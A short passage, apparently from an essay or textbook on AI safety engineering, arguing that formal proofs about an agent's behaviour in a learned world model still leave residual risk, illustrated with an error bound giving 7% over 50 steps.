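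These objections do not make proofs useless. For a braking system, a simple model with generous margins may be accurate enough, and a proof can reveal design errors that tests would miss. The case is weaker for an agent like DROPJ's, which needs a learned simulator because nobody can write down the dynamics. Suppose a verifier examined its behaviour over H steps, using a learned specification. The earlier error bound then gives

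real risk ≤ risk found by the verifier + Hε + m,

where m is the probability that an accident occurs in the world model but the specification does not recognise it. If the verifier proves that the first term is zero, ε is 0.001 and m is 0.02, the real risk over 50 steps could still be 7%. Only better predictions and better human judgements can reduce that figure, and the developer has to estimate both ε and m from data.
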